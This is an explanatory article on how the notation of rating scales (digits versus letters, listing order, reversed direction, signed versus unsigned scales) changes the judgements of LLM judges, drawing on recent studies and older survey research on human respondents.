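# How prompt notation and rating scales affect the judgements of language models

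## What a rating prompt contains

A large language model is a program that takes a written input, the prompt, and continues it piece by piece to produce an answer. People now use these models for judgements that used to need human raters, such as how good a summary is or how toxic a comment is. A language model that rates or compares texts, answers or cases is called an LLM judge. It usually gives its judgement as a number or a letter. The prompt's writer chooses which numbers or letters the model can use, and this choice is the notation of the rating. The same model can judge the same text differently when only the notation changes.

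Developers use LLM judges to score the answers of competing AI systems and rank the systems by their average scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had seven judges rate the same answers with 5 as the best score and again with 1 as the best. On one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), this change led two of the seven judges to put a different system in first place. Social scientists use LLM judges to code thousands of texts. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) sorted ratings of political leaning, sentiment and toxicity into low, middle and high, and found that changing one feature of the scale moved roughly a fifth of the texts into another category. Sometimes a rating alone decides the outcome, as in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, where a solution passes if the judge awards it at least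 50 points out of 100. Similarly, if an operator has a model state its confidence in per cent and sends every answer below 80 to a human, a shift in the stated confidence will change which answers the human sees.

### The parts of the prompt

Jo and colleagues wrote a prompt for rating film reviews that makes a good specimen. The table takes apart its version with five levels.

| Part | Content in the film-review prompt |
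|---|---|
| Task description | "Examine and evaluate the overall sentiment expressed in the given movie review" |
| Criteria (longer version only) | The verdict on the film, the emotional tone, the strength of the language, and whether the reviewer recommends the film |
| Score levels | The whole numbers from 1 to 5 |
| Anchors | Very negative, negative, neutral, positive, very positive |
| Scoring instructions | Rely only on evidence in the text; use the midpoint where the evidence is mixed or missing; use the whole scale |
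| Item | The review |
| Output format | One final score in a small machine-readable record, with no explanation |

A score level is one of the values the scale allows, and an anchor is the verbal description attached to a level. Prompts differ a good deal in how many anchors they supply. The prompt for rating news summaries in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) anchors only the ends of its scale (1 is very poor, 5 is excellent), so the model has to infer what the levels in between mean. The prompt ends with a request for a single number. A program then takes the first valid whole number in the reply. If there is none, the program runs the model once more and allows a longer reply.

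Some prompts also include a reference, which is a good answer to compare the item against. *JudgeMoE* (2026) lists one as an optional component shared by its judge prompts. Kim and colleagues include reference summaries in their prompt for rating summaries, require written reasoning before the score, and reserve a 5 for work in which it is hard to find any flaw.

The score levels also appear outside the line that introduces them. In that summary prompt, they appear in the note on the scale, the rule about the top score and the output format. A companion prompt also presents its reference answer as an example of a 5. Changing the notation in only some of these places will make the prompt inconsistent.

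### From probabilities to a score

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short stretches of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token it knows, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it increases. (*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) similarly models an LLM as a function that gives the log probability of the next token.) Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so by convention "temperature 0" means greedy decoding.

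Suppose a judge, rating a film review from 1 to 5, gives a probability of 0.05 to the token "2", 0.15 to "3", 0.42 to "4" and 0.38 to "5". For a second review, the probabilities of the same tokens are 0.15, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.05. Greedy decoding gives both reviews a 4, but the probability-weighted means are 4.13 and 3.37, which preserve the difference between the judge's assessments. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with GPT-4o and three smaller models, all old by now. The mean matched the preferred answers more accurately than greedy decoding in 92 of 120 comparisons.

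If the prompt requires reasoning before the score, the score's probabilities depend on everything the model has already written, which often mostly determines the score. When GPT-4o rated single answers on one benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of its score distribution averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

Notation can affect a rating because it changes which tokens compete for probability. On a scale of 1 to 5 these tokens are five digits, and with grades they are five letters. A rating of -2 may take two tokens, a minus sign and then a digit. The procedure doesn't guarantee that "B" or "+1" will get the same probability as the equivalent "4".

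### Why identical runs can differ

Greedy decoding does not sample randomly, so two identical requests should produce identical scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that evaluation setups and LLM judges rely on this, but it is often false. Kim and colleagues ran the same prompts twice at temperature 0. Repeat agreement, the share of items that get the same rating both times, ranged from 0.977 (Gemma-4-31B on a five-level scale) to 0.643 (Qwen3.5-27B on a ten-level scale).

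The cause is that a computer rounds after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ need not equal $a+(b+c)$. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In a common 16-bit number format the sum depends on the order of addition, while in a 32-bit format both orders give the same sum. The difference is tiny and usually harmless, but it can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In one pair of greedy runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs chose different words at that point, so each continued from a different text.

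The order of addition changes between runs mostly because of other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect how the software groups its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this account to He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, and Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that varying server load is the primary reason. A small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) is consistent with this account. The model Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and then in four kinds of batch. Its answer diverged from the solo answer at token 58 in a batch of eight, and matched it in the other three. This shows that batching can change an answer, but not how often it does.

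A judge model that writes a paragraph before its score can vary between runs at every token of that paragraph, while one that replies with only a digit can vary only where two scores are almost equally likely. Kim and colleagues required reasoning in all their prompts, which probably explains some of the low agreement between their repeated ratings.

People who run their own models can remove much of this variation, but the models then run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in its serving software. Customers of a commercial provider may not even control the temperature. Jo and colleagues note that Google ignores custom values for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and that OpenAI tells users to leave the setting out when reasoning is on. So a raw difference between two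 notations means little by itself. The useful measure is the excess disagreement, which is how much more two notations disagree than two identical runs do.

### One item or two, and the two sides of notation

The prompts so far have the judge rate one item alone. Wang and colleagues distinguish two alternatives, in which the judge scores two texts in one prompt or states which it prefers. A prompt can also ask for both, as in an example from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) that has the model score Response A and Response B from 1 to 5 on four criteria and then name a winner or a tie. A plain preference needs no numerical scale, but it adds other notation, namely the labels A and B and the order of the two texts. Researchers can also have the judge rate each text separately and then compare the ratings, as Kim and colleagues did on three of their five benchmarks.

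Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that rating an item against a printed list of score levels amounts to answering a multiple-choice question. They found that model judges favoured levels in particular positions in the list.

Notation includes both the symbols in which the model replies and the words and labels it receives and has to act on. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) changes the reply symbols, replacing the digits 1 to 5 with the grades E to A or with Roman numerals. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, changed the input wording. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the instruction "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation", filled the gap with one of ten intensity words (words that state degree, from "slightly" to "drastically"), and recorded the share of time the model allocated.

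The input and answer sides of a prompt need different tests. A rule translates one answer notation into another, so a consistent model should give the same rating after translation. No rule turns an input word such as "considerably" into a number, so the input test can require only that a stronger word not produce a smaller change, and that a word have roughly the same effect from one situation to the next.

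### When a change preserves the meaning

A meaning-preserving change to a prompt is one that should leave the judgement the same once the answer is translated back. A simple example is swapping digits for letters while keeping every anchor.

Turning "5 = excellent" into "1 = excellent" looks far more drastic, and it preserves the meaning too, provided that all the other anchors turn round with it. Kim and colleagues translate the answer back with

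$$\tilde{s} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s$$

which is $6 - s$ on a scale from 1 to 5. A judge that goes by the anchors will write 1 where it used to write 5, and its opinion of the text will not have moved.

Replacing a 0 to 10 scale with a -5 to +5 scale subtracts 5 from every level and keeps the order and direction, but it moves zero to the middle. This does no harm for sentiment, which is a bipolar construct, a quality that runs between two opposites, so zero lands on neutral. Toxicity is unipolar, meaning that it runs from absent to strong. On the old scale 0 meant no toxicity, but on the new one -5 means no toxicity and 0 means a middling amount. A judge could easily read that 0 as "none". Human respondents in survey experiments have reinterpreted signed scales in a similar way, and Jo and colleagues suspect that their models treated 0 as "not toxic". If ratings differ between two such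 scales, the reason may be that the judge interpreted the scales differently, not that it is unstable.

Consistency across prompts is not always good either. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews many studies in which models react to changes they should ignore, including the order and labels of answer options. But models can also fail to react to changes that matter. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed a key word in programming problems, for example "max" to "min", so that the old solution was no longer correct. Only 54% of the generated programs changed accordingly. Those were coding tasks with models from mid-2025, so the figure is not direct evidence about rating prompts today, but a judge that returned the same number even when the meaning of its anchors changed would have the same fault.

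### Putting scores on one scale

To compare ratings from different scales, Jo and colleagues rescale each to run from 0 at the bottom of its scale to 1 at the top:

$$z = \frac{r - \min}{\max - \min}$$

where $r$ is the rating and min and max are the ends of the scale. The result is the normalised score. Take one favourable film review, and a judge whose opinion of it never changes:

| Scale | Rating | Normalised score |
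|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4 | (4 - 1) / 4 = 0.75 |
| -2 to +2 | +1 | (1 + 2) / 4 = 0.75 |
| 0 to 20 | 15 | 15 / 20 = 0.75 |
| 1 to 5, with 1 as the best | 2 | 6 - 2 = 4, then 0.75 |
| 0 to 10, whole numbers only | 7 or 8 | 0.70 or 0.80 |

In the last row, even this ideal judge has to round its score. A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 has no level at 0.75, so the score moves by 0.05. A scale from 1 to 3 allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, so the score moves by 0.25. Some of the difference between two scales can therefore come from rounding rather than a change in judgement.

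The formula also assumes that the same normalised score represents the same standard of work on both scales. This can fail, as in *BenGER*, which converts its 100 points into German law grades from 0 to 18. The pass mark of 50 points corresponds to a grade of 4, but 50 points normalises to 0.50 and a grade of 4 to 0.22.

An ordinal scale puts its levels in order, but the steps between them need not be equal. On an interval scale, equal numerical steps represent equal differences in the quality being rated. Jo and colleagues class the familiar five-level rating scale as ordinal because nothing guarantees that the distance from "negative" to "neutral" equals the distance from "positive" to "very positive". This becomes a practical problem when someone averages the ratings.

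## Choosing the symbols, order and direction of the score levels

The writer of a five-level scale has to choose symbols for the levels, the order in which to list them, and which end of the scale is best. A judge that follows the anchors should give the same ratings whatever the writer chooses. The table shows one change of each kind.

| Version | Levels as the prompt lists them |
|---|---|
| Usual scale | 1 = very poor, 2 = poor, 3 = fair, 4 = good, 5 = excellent |
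| New symbols | E = very poor, D = poor, C = fair, B = good, A = excellent |
| New listing order | 5 = excellent, 4 = good, 3 = fair, 2 = poor, 1 = very poor |
| New direction | 1 = excellent, 2 = good, 3 = fair, 4 = poor, 5 = very poor |

Changing the listing order of a scale keeps each number with its anchor, while reversing the direction gives it the opposite anchor. If the numbers still run from 1 to 5, reversing the direction also moves "excellent" from the end of the list to the start. Listing the reversed scale from 5 down to 1 would put "excellent" back at the end, but the numbers would then run backwards. Reversing the direction therefore always changes the order of either the numbers or the anchors, so a test of direction may also pick up some of the effect of listing order.

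### Digits, letters and Roman numerals

Much of the evidence on level names is old. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* dates from 2025, and its numbers are out of date because newer models have since replaced all five of its judges. Each judge wrote feedback on an answer and then gave a score from 1 to 5. The standard prompt listed the digits in ascending order. Each variant made one change, either replacing the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals, or putting the list in descending or random order. The researchers tested these prompts on four benchmarks. The largest, BiGGen Bench, has 2,780 answers and a separate scoring guide for each task. The table gives the flip rates on BiGGen Bench, which are the percentages of answers whose score differed from the one under the standard prompt.

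| Judge | Letters | Roman numerals | Descending order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.2 | 16.5 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 24.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.5 | 33.0 | 46.2 | 34.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 25.4 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 28.0 |

Most of the GPT-4o scores that changed under letter grades moved to a neighbouring level. Only 18.2% of the scores changed, and the average shift was 0.212 levels over all the answers, which works out at about 1.17 levels for the scores that changed.

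Some of these flips would have happened even if the prompt had not changed. The judges ran at temperature 0, but their written feedback still left plenty of room for random variation. The flip rates compare one run of each prompt, with no second run of the standard prompt as a baseline. Kim and colleagues did run identical prompts twice on BiGGen Bench, with other judges. The second run changed 3% of the scores for Gemma-4-31B, 6% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for GPT-5-mini. Letters would account for about 12 of GPT-4o's 18 percentage points if it varied as much as GPT-4o-mini, but possibly for none of them if it varied as much as GPT-5-mini.

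Comparing the columns with each other is safer because each should contain roughly the same noise. Descending order flipped more scores than either change of symbols for every judge except Qwen3-32B, where it about tied with Roman numerals. So for these judges, the order of the list probably mattered somewhat more than the symbols in it.

A score that changes with the symbols is not necessarily worse. About a sixth of GPT-4o's scores changed, but its rank correlation with human ratings on BiGGen Bench stayed almost the same, at 0.567 with digits, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. Letters raised DeepSeek-V3's correlation on all four benchmarks and lowered GPT-4o's on three. (Two of the benchmarks had no human ratings, so the comparison there was with GPT-4.1's scores.) The study nevertheless recommends an "intentional yet meaningful deviation from convention", such as letter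 grades or a descending list, and warns against random order. This advice seems too strong, because the effects are small and change sign from judge to judge, and GPT-4o's highest correlation on BiGGen Bench, 0.595, came from the random order.

A newer test had a similar result, but it used another small, old model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had Qwen3-8B sort texts into ordered classes, such as five degrees of sentiment, after reading some labelled examples. Compared with digits, letters raised its accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, averaged over five datasets, and the labels "Option_1", "Option_2" and so on raised it by 6.5 points. The letters ran from A for the most negative class to E for the most positive, the opposite of school grades, so "letter labels" can refer to different treatments.

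These findings are a reason to keep the same symbols throughout a project, because a prompt with letters and a prompt with digits may produce different ratings for the same texts. The findings don't justify abandoning digits altogether.

### Words in place of numbers

Score levels can also be phrases instead of symbols. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had four models rate their own confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities after each task, once from 1 to 10 and once with ten phrases that ran from "not at all" to "completely / to the fullest extent". They converted the phrases to the numbers 1 to 10 and computed an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical. It falls if one set is consistently higher than the other, a difference that an ordinary correlation would ignore.

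The table gives the range across the four models. Its last column comes from a second check, in which the models used numbers both times but rated each quality in its own prompt instead of rating all seven together.

| Quality | Numbers against phrases | Rated together against alone |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| Ability | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| Effort | 0.78 to 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
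| Understanding | 0.72 to 0.95 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| Help with goals | 0.62 to 0.83 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Pleasantness | 0.69 to 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Self-esteem | 0.55 to 0.61 | 0.90 to 0.96 |

Self-esteem has the lowest agreement between numbers and phrases, probably because of how the question was worded. Random variation can't be the reason, since the same ratings agreed well in the second check. The numerical scale was bipolar, running from 1 for a very negative effect on self-esteem to 10 for an extremely positive one, so a task with no effect belongs near the middle. The verbal version was unipolar. It asked to what extent the task had a positive impact, so the same task belongs at "not at all", which converts to 1. The questions about goals and pleasantness changed in the same way, and on average they have the next-lowest agreement.

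Phrases and numbers gave similar ratings where the question stayed much the same, as with confidence and ability. Converting phrases to numbers still involves an assumption, because "to a somewhat large extent" may not mean exactly 6. Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept numbers for their main experiments, citing earlier evidence that numerical confidence is better calibrated, meaning it matches the actual success rate more closely.

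Wang and colleagues found that reversing the label list changed about 13% of Qwen3-8B's classifications when the labels were digits and about 72% when they were the class names themselves. The larger figure warrants caution, because a correct reversal of a verbal scale changes only the order in which the names are listed, while reversing a numeric scale also changes what each digit means. A jump this large may come from how the experiment relabelled its examples or converted the answers back.

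### The order of the list, and of the examples

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of listing order without needing to repeat an identical run. For a scale from 1 to 5, they wrote ten lists: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each level therefore appears in each position exactly twice. Even if a judge gives many 4s, the 4 comes first in the list as often as it comes last. A judge with no preference for a position will therefore choose each position 20% of the time, apart from random variation, which should not favour either end.

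On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last level in the list 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first level more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. An ascending list ends with the top score, so it probably leads Gemma-3-27B to give higher scores and GPT-OSS-20B to give lower ones, and a descending list should do the opposite. This would explain why no single order suited all the judges in the older study.

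This bias matters most when someone uses the scores to pick the best answer. On the benchmarks with several candidate answers per prompt, changing only the order of the score levels changed which answer ranked first for 15% to 41% of the prompts, even though the average correlation with human ratings could stay similar.

Averaging ratings over several orders helps some judges. Xu and colleagues compared ten ratings per item from balanced orders with ten from repeats of the ascending order. The ratings from balanced orders agreed better with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, and detectably worse in none. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval. Ten random orders did about as well as the ten balanced ones, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from averaging answers that differ rather than from cancelling the bias exactly. For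 the judges that gained, three orders were enough for roughly two-thirds of the improvement, and five for about 85%.

A prompt that has the judge score several criteria at once contains another list, the criteria themselves, and their order shifted the scores too.

The order and position of labelled examples can also change a model's answers. Wang and colleagues tested ten models, all accessed in June 2026, by giving them 25 labelled sentences from film reviews and then a new sentence to classify. Rearranging the examples changed between 10.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 33.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) of the answers. Placing all or half of the examples after the new sentence changed between 13.5% and 61.5%. These figures count an answer as changed if any of several arrangements changed it, so they are higher than a comparison of two prompts would give. In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 percentage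 points of accuracy when all the examples came after the new sentence, so there seems little reason to put them there.

The score attached to an example also affects the scores a judge gives. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write reference answers that deserved scores from 1 to 4, alongside the existing references that deserved a 5. Several judges tended to give the answer under review a score similar to the reference's when the reference had a score from 1 to 4. A reference with a 5 gave some of the best correlations with human ratings, although it changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench. Those changes do not indicate instability in the same sense, since a good reference answer gives the judge new information.

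### Measuring the effect of direction

Kim and colleagues designed a test of direction that separates it from noise. For a five-level scale it goes as follows.

1. Run the judge with the usual scale, where 5 is excellent.
2. Turn the anchors round so that 1 is excellent, leave the criteria alone, and run the judge again on the same items.
3. Convert each score from the second run with $6 - s$. (On a scale from 1 to 10, use $11 - s$.)
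4. Count the share of items on which the converted score equals the original one. Call this $A_{\text{reversed}}$.
5. Run the usual prompt a second time to get the repeat agreement, $A_{\text{repeat}}$.
6. Subtract:

$$\text{excess disagreement} = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

Two judges on SummEval show why the last two steps are necessary.

| | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
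| Repeat agreement | 0.977 | 0.862 |
| Agreement between the two directions | 0.808 | 0.819 |
| Excess disagreement | 0.169 | 0.04 |

Reversing the scale affects Gemma-4-31B more than GPT-5.4, although the two look equally robust on the middle row alone. Out of 100 ratings, Gemma-4-31B changes about 2 when the same prompt runs again and 19 when the scale is reversed. GPT-5.4 changes 14 on a repeat and 18 on a reversal, so most of its changes have nothing to do with direction. Among the seven judges in the study, Gemma-4-31B ranks second by agreement between directions and sixth by excess disagreement. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations rated on a ten-level scale, it has both the highest agreement between directions (0.623) and the largest excess disagreement (0.333).

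A model with a low excess can still be an unreliable judge. GPT-5.4 still changed one rating in seven when given an identical prompt. On JudgeBench, where exactly one answer in each pair is verifiably correct, its agreement was 0.733 both between repeats and between directions, so its excess was zero. This shows only that no effect of direction was detectable above that much noise.

A judge may be less repeatable on the unfamiliar reversed scale, in which case some of the excess disagreement between directions is extra noise. To check, Kim and colleagues also ran the reversed prompt twice with GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval. Agreement was 90.2% between the two usual runs, 86.6% between the two reversed runs and 65.0% between directions. The excess was 25.2 percentage points with the usual runs as the baseline and 23.4 with the average of the two repeat figures, so extra noise explains only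 a small part of it here.

### How much direction matters, and for what

Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks, giving 35 judge-benchmark pairs. The excess disagreement was above zero in 34 pairs and above 0.02 in 30. In 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval also lay entirely above zero. The 0.02 margin is a practical reference point for an effect worth noticing, not a statistical threshold. On the four benchmarks with five levels, the excess ranged from zero to 0.249. On MT-Bench, which has ten levels, it ranged from 0.067 to 0.333, but the two ranges aren't directly comparable because exact agreement is harder to reach with more levels.

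Larger models did not do better. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger excess than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest judge, did worst on SummEval, BiGGen Bench and JudgeBench.

These effects are real, but the judges still followed the anchors on most items. Agreement between the two directions after conversion was 0.617 to 0.850 on the five-level benchmarks. A judge that ignored the anchors and wrote the same number in both directions would agree with itself only when it wrote a 3.

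Wang and colleagues found similar results in ten newer models. At temperature 0, reversing the labels changed between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of 200 classifications. They assume greedy decoding is deterministic, so they attribute every change to the reversal. That assumption is doubtful for commercial services, for the reasons given in the first section, and also because the requests went through a gateway that chose the provider.

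A second test, at temperature 0.7, included identical repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same 200 answers on the repeat but changed 10.5% of them under reversal. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16.0% on the repeat and 21.0% under reversal, which is not a clear difference with so few items. For six of the ten models, reversal changed significantly more answers than repetition did. Wang and colleagues argue that the other four are biased too and that noise hides it, but their evidence is the greedy test, which had no repeat run, so the question is open. Those four produced the most hidden reasoning, 156 to 512 tokens for a one-character answer, which may be why they were noisier. GPT-5.4, the only model in both studies, had an excess over noise of 0.05 in this test. Kim and colleagues found an excess of 0.04 for it on SummEval and BiGGen Bench, 0.155 on MT-Bench and less than 0.02 on the other two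 benchmarks.

The wording of the scale can make the effect of reversing it much worse. When Wang and colleagues removed the line defining each number, so that Qwen3-8B had to infer the scale from the labelled examples, the share of answers that changed under reversal rose by 49 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only 4 points, so checking accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the problem. Adding a sentence to state which end was the most negative raised the share of changed answers by 5 points. A prompt with an unusual direction needs the full list of numbers and anchors, and probably no other explanation of the scale.

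Reversing the scale also changes the positions of the anchors, but a comparison across studies suggests that listing order doesn't explain the whole effect. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues on SummEval, GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference for a position, while Qwen3.5-27B chose the last position 22.9% of the time and the first 18.4%. Yet reversal affected GPT-OSS-120B more, with an excess disagreement of 0.077, compared with 0.027 for Qwen3.5-27B. The prompts differed between the studies, so this is only a hint.

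The excess is larger for some criteria than for others. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest excess on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency, meaning whether the summary's claims match the source text. On BiGGen Bench, which groups its tasks by capability, theory of mind (reasoning about what other people know and want) was among the three most affected for six of the seven judges. Grounding, which also involves checking an answer against supplied material, was the least affected, with a mean excess of 0.040.

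Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge is more stable when it can check the answer against something external, and relies more on the numbers when it has to form an overall impression. This is a reasonable guess, but some results don't fit it. Safety was the second most affected capability although its criteria are fairly explicit, reasoning was fairly stable although it is open-ended, and GPT-5.4's worst results were on consistency. A proper test would rewrite the criteria and keep the tasks fixed.

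The direction of the scale affects rankings of AI systems less than it affects single ratings. On BiGGen Bench, Gemma-4-31B had an excess of 0.123 but ranked the four systems identically in both directions, as did four other judges. The remaining two, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini, are the judges from the first section that changed which system they ranked first. The rank correlation between the two directions was 0.667 for GPT-OSS-120B, which with four systems means one swapped pair out of six, and 0.286 for GPT-4o-mini. On SummEval, no judge produced the same ranking in both directions, but none did so in two identical runs either. Changing the direction lowered the rank correlation by at most 0.085 more than repeating the run did.

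This is probably because a reversal often shifts the scores of all systems by a similar amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. But if every score drops by a fifth of a level, some answers that used to reach the pass mark will fall below it.

### Averaging over both directions

An obvious response is to rate each item in both directions and take the mean of the original score $s_1$ and the converted score from the reversed scale:

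$$\bar{s} = \frac{s_1 + (6 - s_2)}{2}$$

If a judge gives a 4 on the usual scale and a 3 on the reversed one, the reversed score converts to 3 and the mean is 3.5. Kim and colleagues compared this mean with a single run on the usual scale. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, agreement with humans improved for 13 of 14 pairs of judge and benchmark, but the gains in rank correlation were only 0.003 to 0.040, and four of them could be due to chance. On the three benchmarks that use the judge's scores to pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 pairs, clearly so in nine. For example, Gemma-4-31B went from 82.8% to 85.9% on RewardBench, a benchmark of human preference and safety. Agreement at the level of whole systems did not change detectably.

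Averaging one run in each direction takes twice as many model calls as a single run, the same number as two runs in one direction. Averaging any two runs can reduce noise. It can also produce half points, which can separate two answers that tied at 4. Comparing the method with a single run therefore overstates the benefit of reversing the scale.

For this reason, Kim and colleagues added a control with four open-weight judges and all five benchmarks. They compared the mixed average with the average of two usual runs and with the average of two reversed runs. The mixed average did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 settings. Subtracting one of these differences from the other gives the difference between the reversed and usual averages. The table gives this result for four settings, in percentage points of accuracy.

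| Judge and benchmark | Mixed minus two usual | Mixed minus two reversed | Two reversed minus two usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, RewardBench | +2.84 | +0.19 | +2.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, RewardBench | +2.12 | -0.07 | +2.19 |
| Gemma-4-31B, JudgeBench | +1.56 | +0.68 | +0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, JudgeBench | -1.26 | -1.15 | -0.11 |

On RewardBench almost all of the gain came from reversing the scale, since two runs with 1 as the best score did about as well as one run in each direction. But on SummEval, averaging one run in each direction made Gemma-4-31B agree slightly less with human ratings than two runs in the usual direction did. The better direction therefore depends on the judge and the task, and averaging both mainly reduces the risk of choosing the worse one.

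How well averaging scores from the usual and reversed scales works depends on the kind of error. Suppose a judge writes numbers that are half a level too high, regardless of what they mean. Researchers have looked for such number preferences by having models generate random numbers. This judge overrates every text by half a level on the usual scale and underrates it by half a level on the reversed scale, so the mean is correct. Now suppose another judge uses the usual scale correctly but sometimes treats the reversed scale as if it were the usual one. It gives an excellent answer a 5 both times, but the second 5 converts to 1, so the mean is 3 even though the first rating was correct. As Kim and colleagues point out, the two biases cancel completely only if they are equal in size and opposite in sign after conversion, and reversing the scale does not guarantee this. The sizes of the disagreements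 between the converted scores help to distinguish the two errors, since a small preference for higher or lower numbers mostly produces gaps of one level, while misreading the scale's direction produces gaps of four levels at the ends of the scale.

The mean should also keep its half points. Wang and colleagues rounded it to a whole class, so scores of 3 and 4 gave 4 instead of 3.5, and the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell about 1 percentage point below that of a single run.

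They had more success when they instead showed the model one labelled reference text for each level and asked which was closest to the new text. They repeated this with five sets of references and took a majority vote. Compared with ordinary classification, the share of answers that changed under reversal fell by 18 points, while accuracy fell by less than 1 point. Some of that stability must come from the voting, and five calls per text is a lot.

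Most projects will save work by running the six-step test on a sample before rating everything. If the excess disagreement is small, one direction is enough. If it is large and the sample has human ratings, the designer can compare both directions with those ratings and keep the better one. Without human ratings, the designer can either use both directions or look for a judge with a smaller excess.

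## Choosing between signed and unsigned scales

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer a signed scale, such as -5 to +5, differently from an unsigned one, such as 0 to 10.

### How people read negative numbers

*Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life. Interviewers showed some of them a ladder numbered from 0 to 10 and the others a ladder numbered from -5 to +5. On both ladders, the bottom meant "not at all successful" and the top "extremely successful". Of those shown the unsigned ladder, 34% chose a level from 0 to 5, but only 13% of those shown the signed ladder chose one of the matching levels, from -5 to 0. On a common 0 to 10 scale, the mean rating was 6.4 for the unsigned ladder and 7.3 for the signed one.

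In a second experiment, students who rated their parents' success and childhood happiness also gave higher ratings on the signed scale, and the effect was about as large as for ratings of themselves. This suggests that the effect isn't just due to people disliking giving themselves a negative score. Schwarz and colleagues think the numbers changed what the bottom label meant: "not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0, but failure next to a -5.

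To test this, they had 22 students draw conclusions from another person's rating. When a man had rated his exam results at 2 on the unsigned scale, the students guessed on average that he had failed 0.91 exams. When he had chosen the equivalent -3 on the signed scale, they guessed 1.73. The sample is tiny, but these students had no reason to flatter the man, so the result supports the explanation.

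Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007) found a similar shift in two web surveys, with unipolar questions about frequency and bipolar questions about favourability. Negative numbers at the low end of the scale moved answers towards the high end more than colouring the two ends differently did.

Signed scales can also lower ratings. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed interviews with about 3,300 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, who rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". All five questions had lower means on the signed scale. With answers converted to a 0 to 10 range, the mean for the effect on people in the world was 2.56 on the signed scale and 3.19 on the unsigned one, and the share of answers below the midpoint was 82% compared with 71%. They suggest that negative numbers lead people to answer more harshly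 on an emotionally charged topic.

A simpler explanation may cover both directions. A 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 looks like a moderate answer, while a 0 in the middle of a signed scale looks like "no effect" or "no opinion". Someone with a mild opinion would then move off the middle, towards the side they already favour. Sangster, Willits and colleagues report results that fit this in *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales*, which compared -3 to +3 with 1 to 7 in 24 experiments. University students and staff, who mostly liked their universities, chose the midpoint less often on the signed scale and the levels above it more often. Crop farmers who answered questions about the cattle industry, which hardly concerned them, chose the midpoint more often when it was labelled 0.

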